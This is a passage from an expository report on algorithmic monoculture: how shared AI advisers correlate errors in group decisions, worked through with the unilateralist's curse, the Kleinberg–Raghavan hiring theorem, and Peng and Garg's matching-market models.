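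So the same adviser could be accurate enough for one group and far too inaccurate for another. Beaumaster and Schrater conclude the same about certifying AI systems by their accuracy. A pass mark set by assuming that errors are independent is too strict where the damage from errors overlaps, and too lenient where members are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

However, weighing the two mistakes correctly can matter more than allowing for correlation. Li and Hai tested their theory on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Choosing the required number of approvals according to how bad each mistake was, while still assuming independence, gave 82% of the total improvement over majority voting. Allowing for correlation gave the remaining 18%, although it changed the chosen rule in about 41% of cases. They only tested cases where one mistake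 was at most four times as bad as the other, and the difference could easily be larger for an irreversible release.

### A remedy that misfires

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for four actors who can't communicate, on the assumption that their errors are independent. If all four are repeating one adviser's estimate, there is no unilateralist's curse to correct and the extra caution is unnecessary.

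The loss can be calculated in their model, where the true values and the errors both follow the standard normal curve. On average, the true value is half the estimate S, because half of the variance in S is error. If everyone acts on the same estimate whenever it exceeds a threshold T, the expected value per proposal is φ(T/√2)/√2, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Raising T from 0 to 1 multiplies this by e^(−1/4), or 0.78, a loss of about 22%. If five actors had independent errors, the best threshold would be about 1.13, and using that threshold when they share one estimate would lose 27%.

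The table gives the expected value for four actors when any one can act. Perfect knowledge would be worth 0.40.

| | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent judgments | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| One shared judgment | 0.28 | 0.22 |

With a shared adviser, raising the threshold to 1 lowers the chance of a wrong action on a single release from 15.9% to 2.3%, but it raises the chance of wrongly delaying a release worth +1 from 15.9% to 50%. The chance of wrongful delay was only 6.3% for four independent governments. If a wrong release would be far worse than a wrong delay, the governments might still want a high threshold. They would then choose it because of the stakes, and the number of governments should not affect it.

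The table also shows that one shared judgment beats four independent ones only if the independent actors ignore the curse. Four independent actors who correct for it do best, because their four estimates contain more information than one. But this correction works only if every actor understands the problem and holds back, whereas sharing an adviser helps even when none of them do.

A shared adviser resembles the norm under which only the tallest person may take the step. In both cases the decision depends on a single error, so the expected value is 0.28. Under the norm, however, the other four governments still have views of their own, which the tallest could ask for before acting, while governments that share an adviser have no separate views to offer. Governments could also come to share an adviser without noticing, whereas the norm requires an agreement.

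Either arrangement depends on everyone keeping to it. If one government drops the shared model and judges for itself, the chance of a wrong release under the any-one-can-act rule rises from 15.9% to 29.2%, because a mistake by either the model or that government is now enough to cause one. Under unanimity, the chance falls from 15.9% to 2.5%, because both would have to be wrong. Under majority rule nothing changes, because the remaining four outvote the fifth.

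### What agreement is worth

Before a release, the governments would see only whether they agreed. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong. How reassuring the agreement should be depends on the correlation between the advisers' errors, which can't be measured from the votes on one question.

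Suppose a release is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and all five governments approve it. If their judgments are independent, the chance that the release is harmful is about 0.02%. At an error correlation of 0.5 it is 2.5%, and with a fully shared adviser it is 15.9%, the same as after a single approval. Governments that fully shared an adviser but treated their judgments as independent would underestimate the chance of harm by a factor of more than 600.

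Li and Hai point out that errors may be more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, for example if every model misses the same kind of hidden hazard. Unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of quality than approval with some dissent, and in extreme cases the best rule rejects a unanimously approved proposal.

Disagreement is often a healthy sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a panel of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, has a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers are on each side of about 61% of questions. In their simulated panels with correlated errors, these splits are rarer. Five independent governments would disagree about the release worth −1 nearly 58% of the time. Easy questions produce agreement even among independent advisers, but if the governments had agreed on every hard question for years,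 they would have reason to suspect that their advice had a common source.

People may not draw that inference without help. *Too Good to Be True* reports an experiment in which signals could be correlated depending on the truth, so too much evidence in one direction was a reason for doubt. Participants did poorly overall, and deciding in groups changed their accuracy little.

### Whoever decides first

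These calculations all assume that the governments decide at the same moment. In practice, each would gather evidence until it felt sure enough, and the first to release its mosquitoes would decide for everyone. Mathematicians have studied how partly shared evidence affects whoever decides first.

*Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models identical agents that collect evidence in steps. At each step, either all of them see the same observation or each sees a private one. An agent decides once its evidence favours one answer strongly enough, and no agent sees what the others have decided. All the agents are equally confident when they decide, but the first to decide is less likely to be right than a lone observer would be. Early deciders can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones.

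This happens because a misleading shared observation pushes everyone the wrong way, while private observations mostly push back towards the truth. An agent whose private evidence happens to agree with the misleading shared evidence decides quickly, while those with better private evidence are still hesitating. Their hesitation is a sign that the first decider may be wrong, but the first decider can't see it. The loss is worst when about half of the evidence is shared, and it disappears when all or none of it is. A majority vote among the early deciders barely helps, since the same misleading evidence reached all of them.

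The larger losses come from groups of around a hundred, so the loss for a handful of governments is probably smaller. Stickler and colleagues give an exact formula for a simple case with two agents, each of which decides when the odds reach about 7.4 to 1. When half of the evidence is shared, the first agent to decide is right 86.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for a lone observer (calculated here from their formula). The model also counts a decision against acting as a first decision, but a government that decides against a release leaves the other four free to go ahead. The danger comes from the first decision *to release*, and the published figures don't give its accuracy separately.

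Starting biases can matter more than evidence. *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (Linn, Lawley and colleagues, 2024) shows that in large groups of independent agents, the first to decide is almost certainly the one with the strongest initial bias, and it follows that bias whatever the truth is. The last to decide behaves as if it had started with no bias. The proof concerns groups that grow without limit, but when the starting views are well separated, the effect is nearly complete with about 100 agents. Five governments are too few for an effect this strong, but an AI that gave all five the same initial leaning towards release would still most influence whichever government moved fastest.

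Stickler and colleagues note that when some agents have better evidence than others, the best informed tend to decide early and can be more accurate than those who follow. A government that releases first may have run the best field trials, or it may have wanted a release from the start.

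## When actors choose among options: the Kleinberg and Raghavan theorem

Suppose two of the five governments set their mosquitoes aside to look for other ways to fight malaria. Each will fund one proposal from the same list: a vaccine, a drug and an insecticide. Neither wants to fund one the other is already funding. A shared adviser now influences which proposals get funded, and its mistakes can leave a good one without money.

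Kleinberg and Raghavan proved their theorem for choices with this structure. They stated it in terms of hiring, which is the easiest form to start with.

### The model

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same n candidates. Candidate i has a true value xᵢ, which is the same for both firms, and candidates are numbered from best to worst, so x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ. The firms can't observe these values, so they rely on rankings that may contain mistakes. Each firm can make its own ranking, independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that gives the same ranking to both firms if they both use it.

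The firms then hire in random order. The first takes its top-ranked candidate, and the second takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Candidates accept any offer. When a firm chooses how to rank, it knows how accurate both methods are, but not whether it will hire first.

Kleinberg and Raghavan describe accuracy with a parameter θ, written θ_H for the private (human) rankings and θ_A for the algorithm. Its exact meaning depends on how the mistakes arise. If a firm sees each candidate's value plus random noise, for example, the standard deviation of the noise is 1/θ. The theorem needs θ to behave sensibly in three ways:

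- The probability of each possible ranking changes smoothly as θ changes.
- As θ grows without limit, the correct ranking becomes certain.
- A higher θ gives a better top candidate on average. If someone removes candidates from the finished ranking, the best one left is at least as good on average as it would be with a lower θ.

The theorem also needs the two conditions in the next subsection. If they hold, then for any private accuracy θ_H there is some higher shared accuracy θ_A at which using the algorithm is a strictly dominant strategy (each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does), yet social welfare would be higher if both firms ranked privately. The theorem guarantees only that at least one such θ_A exists, not that every more accurate algorithm does harm.

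### The two conditions

The first condition is a *preference for the first position*. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that π places first and second. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

where E means the average and the bar means "given that". If σ has a different favourite, that is a reason to doubt π's favourite. The condition requires that π's favourite is still better on average than π's runner-up.

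The condition holds exactly when the firm that hires second does better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one. Suppose the first firm has hired σ's favourite. If the second firm also uses σ, it gets σ's runner-up. If it uses π, it gets π's favourite when the two rankings disagree about who is best, and π's runner-up when they agree. The runners-up on π and σ are equally good on average, so the second firm's average gain from independence comes only from cases where the favourites differ, and in those cases it is the average of π₁ − π₂.

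Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate this with a committee that wants to hire two people. It ranks all the candidates and hires its favourite. For the second hire, it could take the runner-up, or meet again the next day, make a fresh ranking and hire the favourite among those left. Under the first condition, meeting again is better.

The second condition, *preference for weaker competition*, requires that a firm hiring second with a private ranking do better, on average, when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. A less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best candidate available, but the condition fails for some kinds of ranking error.

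### The proof, step by step

U_A and U_H are the average values of the first firm's hire when it uses the algorithm and a private ranking, respectively. For the second firm's hire, the subscript has two letters, the first firm's method and then the second's. For example, U_AH is the average value of the second firm's hire when the first firm uses the algorithm and the second uses a private ranking. Social welfare is the sum of the two hires' average values, so it is W_AA = U_A + U_AA when both firms use the algorithm and W_HH = U_H + U_HH when both rank privately.

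1. Suppose the other firm ranks privately. The algorithm is then the better choice whenever θ_A > θ_H. It gives a better first pick (U_A > U_H), and it does at least as well with whatever the other firm leaves (U_HA ≥ U_HH).

2. Suppose instead that the other firm uses the algorithm, and that the algorithm is only as accurate as a private ranking. The two methods give equally good first picks, but by the first condition U_AA < U_AH. Sharing is therefore the worse choice: U_A + U_AA < U_H + U_AH.

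3. Now make the algorithm nearly perfect. Two firms that share it will almost certainly hire the two best candidates, and a firm with a fallible private ranking can't match that. Sharing is now the better choice: U_A + U_AA > U_H + U_AH.

4. Both sides change smoothly with θ_A, so they must be equal at some accuracy θ\* in between. There U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH, and the left side is W_AA.

5. By the second condition, U_HH > U_AH. At θ\*, therefore, W_HH = U_H + U_HH > U_H + U_AH = W_AA, and both firms would do better if both ranked privately.

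6. Raise θ_A very slightly above θ\*. Sharing becomes strictly better for each firm, while welfare changes too little to close the gap from step 5.

The harm arises because each firm ignores its effect on its rival. At θ\*, a firm whose rival uses the shared algorithm is indifferent between the two methods, but its own use of the algorithm makes it a stronger competitor and leaves its rival with worse candidates.

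### An example with three candidates

This example, worked out for this report, uses the Mallows model, a standard way of generating imperfect rankings. Its accuracy parameter is φ, and θ = φ − 1. The probability of a ranking depends only on how many pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, and each wrong pair divides the probability by φ. If φ is 1, every order is equally likely. If φ is 2, a ranking with one wrong pair is half as likely as the correct one.

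Let candidates A, B and C be worth 2, 1 and 0, and let φ be 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Private (φ = 2) | Shared (φ = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

A private ranking puts A first with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7, so the first firm's hire is worth 1.429 on average. What the second firm gets depends on who has gone:

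- If A has gone, the second firm correctly prefers B to C two-thirds of the time, for an average of 0.667.
- If B has gone, it prefers A to C with probability 16/21, for an average of 1.524.
- If C has gone, it prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, for an average of 1.667.

Weighting these by 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 gives 1.054. Each firm is equally likely to hire first, so the expected value for each is (1.429 + 1.054) / 2, or about 1.241.

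If both firms share a list, the first firm's hire is worth 1.478 on average, and the second firm's hire, who is second on the list, is worth exactly 1 on average. Each firm therefore expects a hire worth 1.239. The same method gives the two remaining cases.

| A firm's expected payoff | The other firm ranks privately | The other firm shares |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks privately | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| It shares | 1.282 | 1.239 |

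Sharing is better in both columns, so both firms share. Each gets 1.239, less than the 1.241 it would get if both ranked privately. The better list raises the value of the first hire by 0.049, but using it twice lowers the value of the second hire by 0.054.

The two firms always hire two of the three candidates, so their total depends only on which one they leave out. If both use the shared ranking, A goes unhired when that ranking puts A last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If each uses its own private ranking, A goes unhired only when both firms choose someone else over A. This happens 11.6% of the time, even though each private ranking is less accurate than the shared one.

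The paradox holds only in a narrow range of shared accuracy. When private accuracy is 2, the range runs from about 2.14 to about 2.22. Below it, a firm whose rival uses the shared list would rather rank privately. Above it, the shared list is accurate enough that social welfare is higher when both firms use it than when both rank privately. The loss is greatest at the bottom of the range, at about 0.8% of social welfare.

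In this example, the total value of the two firms' hires is highest when one firm uses the shared algorithm and the other ranks privately. The total is then 2.509, compared with 2.483 if both rank privately and 2.478 if both use the algorithm. The mixed arrangement gives a higher total than both using the algorithm until the algorithm's accuracy reaches about 2.5, so the firms can still be using the algorithm too much when the paradox no longer occurs.

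### The comparison with roads

In the textbook version of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a shortcut opens that takes no time to drive and lets drivers take both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. A narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes, so every driver prefers it to a wide one. All 4,000 use both narrow stretches, and the trip now takes 80 minutes.

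The algorithm is like the shortcut in Braess's paradox, because each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than before it existed. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, note that the effect occurs only on networks whose users act independently and without cooperating. The same is true of the hiring version, because two firms that could make a binding agreement would both rank privately. Without such an agreement, a firm that expected the other to rank privately could raise its payoff from 1.241 to 1.282 by using the algorithm.

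Hedden and Raghavan relate the theorem to the prisoner's dilemma for this reason. The worked example differs from the usual dilemma because the firms' total payoff is highest when exactly one firm defects. Two firms that hired repeatedly could do best by taking turns using the algorithm.

The harm in the hiring model comes from losing a second opinion, whereas the harm in traffic comes from crowding, and an extra car causes the same delay whatever its driver knows. If two firms' private rankings were always identical, they would have no second opinion to lose, and a more accurate algorithm could only help them.

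### How large the effect is

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, three firms choose among four candidates with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and φ is 1.75 for the private rankings and 2 for the algorithm. Every firm chooses the algorithm and gets about .551, but each would get about .552 if all used private rankings. The paradox can therefore occur with more than two firms, though Kleinberg and Raghavan leave a general proof for larger groups as an open question.

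In another case, with three candidates and Gaussian noise (normally distributed errors), welfare is about 4% lower when both firms share a ranking than when both rank privately. The candidates' values in that case are centred on zero, which affects the percentage. If we subtract 1 from every value in the worked example, the candidates are worth 1, 0 and −1, and every ranking and choice stays the same. The loss is still 0.003 per firm, but it rises from 0.2% to 1.1% of welfare.

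Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that the best achievable welfare can be positive while welfare with a shared algorithm is negative, and they call this a strong kind of negative result. But welfare can change sign without the loss being large. If the three candidates are worth 0.76, −0.24 and −1.24, each firm gets +0.001 when both rank privately and −0.001 when both share. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later put a general limit on the loss for candidates whose values are never negative. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 theorem.)

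A small loss can still matter if it happens in every round of hiring and nobody notices. Kleinberg and Raghavan expect such a loss to be hard to notice because it involves no sudden failure.

The effect also depends heavily on the private rankings being independent. Hedden and Raghavan object that real judges share a culture, biases and much of their information. Suppose that in the worked example the two firms' private rankings are identical some fraction of the time, because both firms relied on the same evidence, and are otherwise independent. If that fraction is above about 10%, ranking privately is no longer better than sharing. For the least accurate algorithm that still produces the paradox, the threshold is about 37%. Two governments whose scientists read the same malaria research could easily exceed either threshold.

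### Where the theorem fails

Whether the two conditions hold depends on how the mistakes arise. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that both hold in the Mallows model, whatever the candidates are worth. But the model uses only the order of the candidates and ignores their values. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) illustrates this weakness with items worth 10, 9 and 0. A sensible judge would confuse the 10 with the 9 much more often than the 9 with the 0, but the Mallows model makes both mistakes equally likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution about this version of their result, because a model that ignores values can make the losses arbitrarily large.

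Random utility models avoid this problem by adding noise to each candidate's value and ranking the results. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that with three candidates, both conditions hold for Gaussian noise and for Laplacian noise, which has a sharper peak and produces large errors more often than Gaussian noise does. With 15 candidates, Laplacian noise can violate the first condition, and the second firm then does better with the shared ranking than with an equally accurate private one. They didn't settle whether Gaussian noise always satisfies the conditions with more than three candidates.

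The paradox never occurs in the Plackett–Luce model. This model fills a ranking from the top down, choosing each place from the remaining candidates with probability proportional to exp(θx), which favours better candidates. The model therefore fills second place on an existing list exactly as it would fill first place on a new list of the remaining candidates. The second firm gains nothing from a fresh ranking of equal accuracy, so both firms should use the most accurate ranking available.

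The second condition can fail too. In a counterexample from the paper, the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the noise is usually moderate but occasionally huge. A more accurate rival is no more likely to hire the best candidate, but it is more likely to hire the middle one instead of the worst. If the rival has hired the middle candidate, the second firm chooses between the 3 and the 0, which it almost never confuses, so its expected hire is worth about 3. If the rival has hired the worst candidate, the second firm chooses between the 3 and the 2 and picks the 2 about a quarter of the time, so its expected hire is worth about 2.75. The second firm therefore prefers the more accurate rival.

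These exceptions make it hard to predict from the theorem alone whether a particular shared adviser will do harm. That depends on whether the adviser's second choice is worse than another judge's first choice among the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that anyone who can simulate the candidates and the errors can test both conditions for a particular case, even without a proof.

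Kleinberg and Raghavan also computed the best choices for a larger group, in which five firms hire from six candidates in a known order under the Mallows model. When the algorithm is more accurate than the private rankings, the first firm should always use it. For the other four, each of the sixteen possible combinations of algorithm and private ranking is best at some level of accuracy. A group that wanted to keep some independent judgment therefore could not rely on a simple rule, such as having early movers use the algorithm and late movers use their own rankings.

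### Choosing projects from a common list

The theorem applies fairly directly to the two governments choosing among three malaria proposals, or to a few powerful actors who each choose a different safety project or strategy from a common ranking. Let the vaccine, the drug and the insecticide be worth 2, 1 and 0. If the governments choose in turn and each wants its own project to be as good as possible, all the numbers in the worked example apply here too. With a shared adviser, the vaccine gets no money 12.4% of the time.

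The theorem assumes that each actor cares only about its own pick, whereas in the theory of the unilateralist's curse every actor wants what is best for the group. If both governments want the largest total benefit from malaria research, the trap disappears in this example. When one government uses the shared ranking, the other would choose to rank privately, because that raises the total from 2.478 to 2.509. When one ranks privately, the other would use the shared ranking, which raises the total from 2.483 to 2.509. As long as they can agree on who does which, they would reach the best arrangement. The paradox is therefore more likely among companies competing for the best project, or ministries that want credit for their own, than among the public-spirited actors in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model.

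Timing matters much more than accuracy. In the theorem, the second firm can see which candidate has already been taken. Two governments that choose at the same time may fund the same project. Suppose a second payment to that project adds nothing. If both governments follow the shared list, they always choose the same project, and the total is only 1.478. If they rank the projects privately, they often choose different ones by chance, and the total is 2.122. The shared list therefore lowers the total by about 30%.

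If the adviser told one government to fund the top option on its list and the other to fund the second, the total would return to 2.478, well above what the governments get by ranking privately and choosing at the same time. Almost all of the loss comes from both governments choosing the same option. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) similarly concludes that firms doing research and development should treat pooling information and assigning projects as separate problems. A company that combines its analysts' reports with shared models may rank its projects better but then assign too much laboratory capacity to the top one. The paper suggests reserving capacity for minority hypotheses or rewarding people for what they add to the total. Such rewards would also give competing actors the same motives as the two public-spirited governments.

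Actors could also spread out without being told to. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that welfare can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of following it. Firms that hire in turn have less need to do this. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a firm free to ignore its list does not have to act differently. When two governments choose at the same time, one might deliberately pick the second-ranked project, but without communication both may do so. The best they can do is choose randomly, each picking the top project about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. The total is then 1.88, which is better than if they always copied each other but worse than if they ranked the projects privately.

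AI agents that act for governments or companies may be especially bad at spreading out across the available options. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studies a game in which a choice is worth less when more players make it. After receiving the same warning, the agents avoided the less crowded road, whereas people took it. Agents built from one model may interpret a shared message in the same way, which links decisions that should be separate. The paper also cites earlier work in which groups of language models struggled when success required them to choose different actions.

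The assumption that every firm must hire somebody matters more for dangerous choices. If firms can decline to hire in the version with candidates worth 0.76, −0.24 and −1.24, the firm that chooses second expects a negative value from anyone it could hire, so it hires nobody. Only the first firm's pick then counts, and its expected value is 0.238 with the shared ranking and 0.189 with a private one. Letting firms decline therefore reverses the result and makes sharing better.

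### Why a single yes-or-no question does not fit

The theorem does not apply when all five governments ask whether to release the mosquito. If "release" and "do not release" were the model's two candidates, the first government to choose "release" would make that option unavailable to the others, whereas in reality they could still choose it.

The theorem also needs at least three options and a second choice to fall back on. When two firms choose from two candidates, they hire both whatever their rankings are, so welfare never changes. Kleinberg and colleagues make the general point that welfare depends only on which candidates get hired, so it stays the same when firms and candidates are equal in number. The first condition also fails with two candidates. If two equally accurate rankings disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the favourite on either list is worth no more on average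 than the runner-up. For a yes-or-no question, the effect of shared error depends instead on the decision rule, as calculated above.

Hedden and Raghavan distinguish exclusive options from non-exclusive ones. A job is exclusive. So is a drug patent, because only one firm can hold it. Drug companies using the same algorithm would therefore have a reason not to pursue the same compound. Film awards are not exclusive, since every jury can choose the same actor. A mosquito release is also non-exclusive.

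Sharing can do a different kind of harm when options are not exclusive but actors choose repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan model people who keep choosing between two options with unknown success rates and always pick the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option permanently. Groups with separate records are less likely to all abandon it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely to misjudge which option is better. The result could matter for choosing among malaria drugs, which doctors can try many times, but it gives little guidance on an irreversible release.

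Some decisions combine a choice from a list with a yes-or-no question whose outcome everyone shares. Five governments might have to decide which of three mosquito designs each should develop, and whether to release any of them. The designs carry different risks, and if the governments share an adviser when choosing among them, the safest design could go undeveloped. The governments could reasonably want separate advisers when choosing what to develop and a shared one when any of them could release the result alone.

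## How large the loss can be, and when pooling removes it

In the examples Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out for their theorem, social welfare falls by between a fraction of a percent and about 4% when two or three firms share a ranking. The loss can be much larger when many firms must use one algorithm. It shrinks if each firm can choose its source of advice, and it can disappear if someone combines the firms' separate estimates into a single better one.

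### A market with many firms

Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), model a labour market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Every applicant has a true value v, and all firms want the applicants with the highest values. Applicants' preferences among firms vary at random. A firm sees only a score, equal to v plus an error X. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same score for an applicant. Under polyculture, each firm sees its own score, with an independent error.

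The model assumes that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. Since the firms are alike, a stable matching comes down to a single cutoff. Every firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above the cutoff, applicants take the offer they like best, and the cutoff sits at the level that exactly fills the jobs. With m firms, an applicant finds work if

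- v + X > P_mono under monoculture
- v + (the largest of X₁, …, X_m) > P_poly under polyculture

With separate scores, whether an applicant is hired depends on their best score. Each applicant has m chances at a high score, so the cutoff P_poly must be higher than P_mono to fill the same number of jobs.

Peng and Garg prove that if the errors have light tails (very large errors are extremely rare, as with the normal curve), the polyculture market approaches perfection as the number of firms grows. Applicants above a certain true value almost certainly find work, and those below it almost certainly don't, even though the firms share nothing with each other. Under monoculture, the number of firms makes no difference, and some of the best applicants always miss out.

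The gap is modest with only two firms. In an example from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), half of all applicants are highly productive, and AI agents screen them by reading either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. When both firms' agents read the same kind of document, 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive, compared with 73% when they read different kinds.

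### Why the result depends on rare, large errors

An earlier version of Peng and Garg's paper, *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), uses an example with two applicants, Alice and Bob. Alice is better, but Bob has a 25% chance of beating her on any single score. The table, calculated for this report, gives the chance that Bob's best score beats Alice's for three kinds of error.

| Number of independent scores each | Normal errors | Gumbel errors | Long-tailed errors |
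|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| 100 | 6% | 25% | 47% |

With normal errors, the highest of many draws is fairly predictable. Alice and Bob each get about equally lucky in their best score, so the difference in their true values decides whose best score is higher. Gumbel errors have a tail that shrinks exponentially, and the highest of a hundred draws is exactly as unpredictable as a single draw. In the last column, the chance of an error above x falls only as fast as 1/x². The highest score then depends mostly on who had the largest error, and Alice's advantage hardly matters.

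Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove the general version of the last column. They call errors long-tailed if an error known to exceed a very large value almost certainly exceeds it by any fixed amount. In their model of college admissions, when errors are long-tailed and there are many colleges, every student has the same chance of a place, whatever their true value. This holds for any pattern of student preferences and for colleges of different sizes, as long as none is disproportionately large.

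The loss comes from judging applicants by their best score. If the market instead averaged each applicant's ten scores, Bob would have a 1.6% chance of beating Alice when errors are normal, compared with 12% when only the best score counts. With enough scores, averaging also works for long-tailed errors, provided they have a finite mean.

Peng and Garg tested the theory with models trained on census data from Texas, treating whether a person earned above a threshold as their true value. They trained 45 simple models, each on a different pair of facts about a person, and kept the 20 most accurate. They then drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy, and compared five firms sharing one model with five firms using one each. Separate models picked better applicants than the best shared model in 47 of the 50 sets. In California they did so in only 19 sets, though they beat the average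 shared model in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors there may not have had light enough tails. Models trained on the same data are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so the Texas result is stronger evidence than the theorem alone that separate scores can help in practice.

### The same rule with a fixed threshold

An applicant needs only one firm to think highly of them, just as a mosquito release under the any-one-can-act rule needs only one government to approve it. Yet extra independent judges improve hiring and make a wrong release more likely, because only the hiring cutoff rises automatically. A labour market has a fixed number of jobs, so adding firms raises the cutoff, which cancels the effect of everyone's extra chances. The number of releases isn't fixed, so the governments' cutoff stays at zero unless they raise it themselves.

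Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that actors who can't communicate raise their threshold for acting. With five independent governments and normal errors, a threshold of 1.13 lowers the chance of wrongly releasing a mosquito worth −1 from 57.8% to 8.0%, and leaves a 5.1% chance of wrongly holding back one worth +1 (calculated here, like the figures in the next paragraph). Peng and Garg's theorem implies that this remedy would become nearly perfect with very many governments if their errors had light tails. With long-tailed errors it would fail, because the most favourable estimate would give almost no information about the release.

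If errors have long tails, very harmful releases are also more likely to be approved than the earlier figures suggest. Suppose each government's errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a 1/x² tail, scaled so that each government still has a 15.9% chance of misjudging a release worth −1. The chance that at least one of five governments judging independently approves a release worth −3 is then about 14%, compared with under 1% for normal errors. With a shared adviser, it is about 3%. An adviser that is usually close to the truth but sometimes misses a whole class of hazard would have errors closer to this distribution than to a normal one.

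### Who gains from a shared score

The same number of people find work in both of Peng and Garg's markets, since the number of jobs is the same. But when firms share a score, everyone who finds work gets their first choice, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at every firm. With separate scores, many people have offers only from firms they like less.

The losers are good applicants with one unlucky score. If there are many firms with separate scores, somebody will almost certainly recognize them, but under a shared score nobody does. Some of these applicants are both more likely to get their favourite job under monoculture and more likely to get no job at all, so which system they prefer depends on how they feel about risk. (Whether this amounts to unfair exclusion is a separate dispute, which the next section takes up.)

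A shared score also removes the advantage of applying widely, because each additional application gets the same evaluation rather than another chance at a lucky one. In the United States in 2021–22, applicants who sent 15 or more college applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

This matters for the five governments if somebody else is promoting the release. A company that wants one of them to use its unsafe mosquito (worth −1) has a 15.9% chance of approval from any one government. If the governments judge independently, the company can raise its chance of getting at least one approval to 57.8% by approaching all five. If they share an adviser, it gains nothing by asking a second government.

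### A limit on the loss when firms choose

Unlike Peng and Garg's firms, those in Kleinberg and colleagues' model choose whether to share an algorithm. There can be any number of firms, and each picks one source of rankings from a menu that can include several shared algorithms and private judges. The firms then hire one candidate each, in random order. The price of anarchy is the best achievable social welfare divided by the welfare reached when each firm follows its own interest. It is at most 2 in this model, so self-interested firms never lose more than half of the welfare they could have achieved together. In the three-candidate example of the previous section, the ratio is only about 1.01.

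The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. For each firm, it checks whether an earlier firm actually hired the candidate that this firm would hire in the best arrangement.

1. Suppose the candidates already taken account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value. Somebody has hired them, so actual welfare is at least half of the best.
2. Otherwise, more than half of the value belongs to candidates who are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the source it uses in the best arrangement, and it would then expect to hire someone at least as good as that candidate. In equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms' actual hires must already be worth at least half of the best total.

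No smaller bound would hold in general. Suppose only two candidates among a great many are any good, one worth 1 and the other slightly less. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another always puts both good candidates near the top, in random order. Every firm may prefer the first algorithm, because whichever firm hires first is sure to get the best candidate. But the second good candidate then almost always goes unhired, and the firms together lose nearly half the value they could have had.

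The bound requires that candidates' values are never negative and that each source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the others. Kleinberg and colleagues show that most standard models of ranking error meet the second condition, including those with normal errors. They also show that if the right order is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)². For a source that is up to twice as likely to reverse two candidates as to rank them correctly, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 5. If there is no limit on how biased sources can be, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

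This result is fairly reassuring for the governments choosing which malaria project to fund, as long as their advisers don't systematically favour bad projects. It doesn't apply to the decision to release a mosquito, because a harmful release has a negative value. The price of anarchy also compares outcomes only with the best use of the available advisers, so if there is only one adviser, it is exactly 1, however bad the advice is.

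### Choosing without feedback

Letting firms choose whether to use a shared algorithm limits the damage. As more firms hire from the same list, more of the good candidates it misses remain available, and a firm with another source of information can hire them. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a monoculture can last only if its algorithm is accurate enough that newcomers can't do much better.

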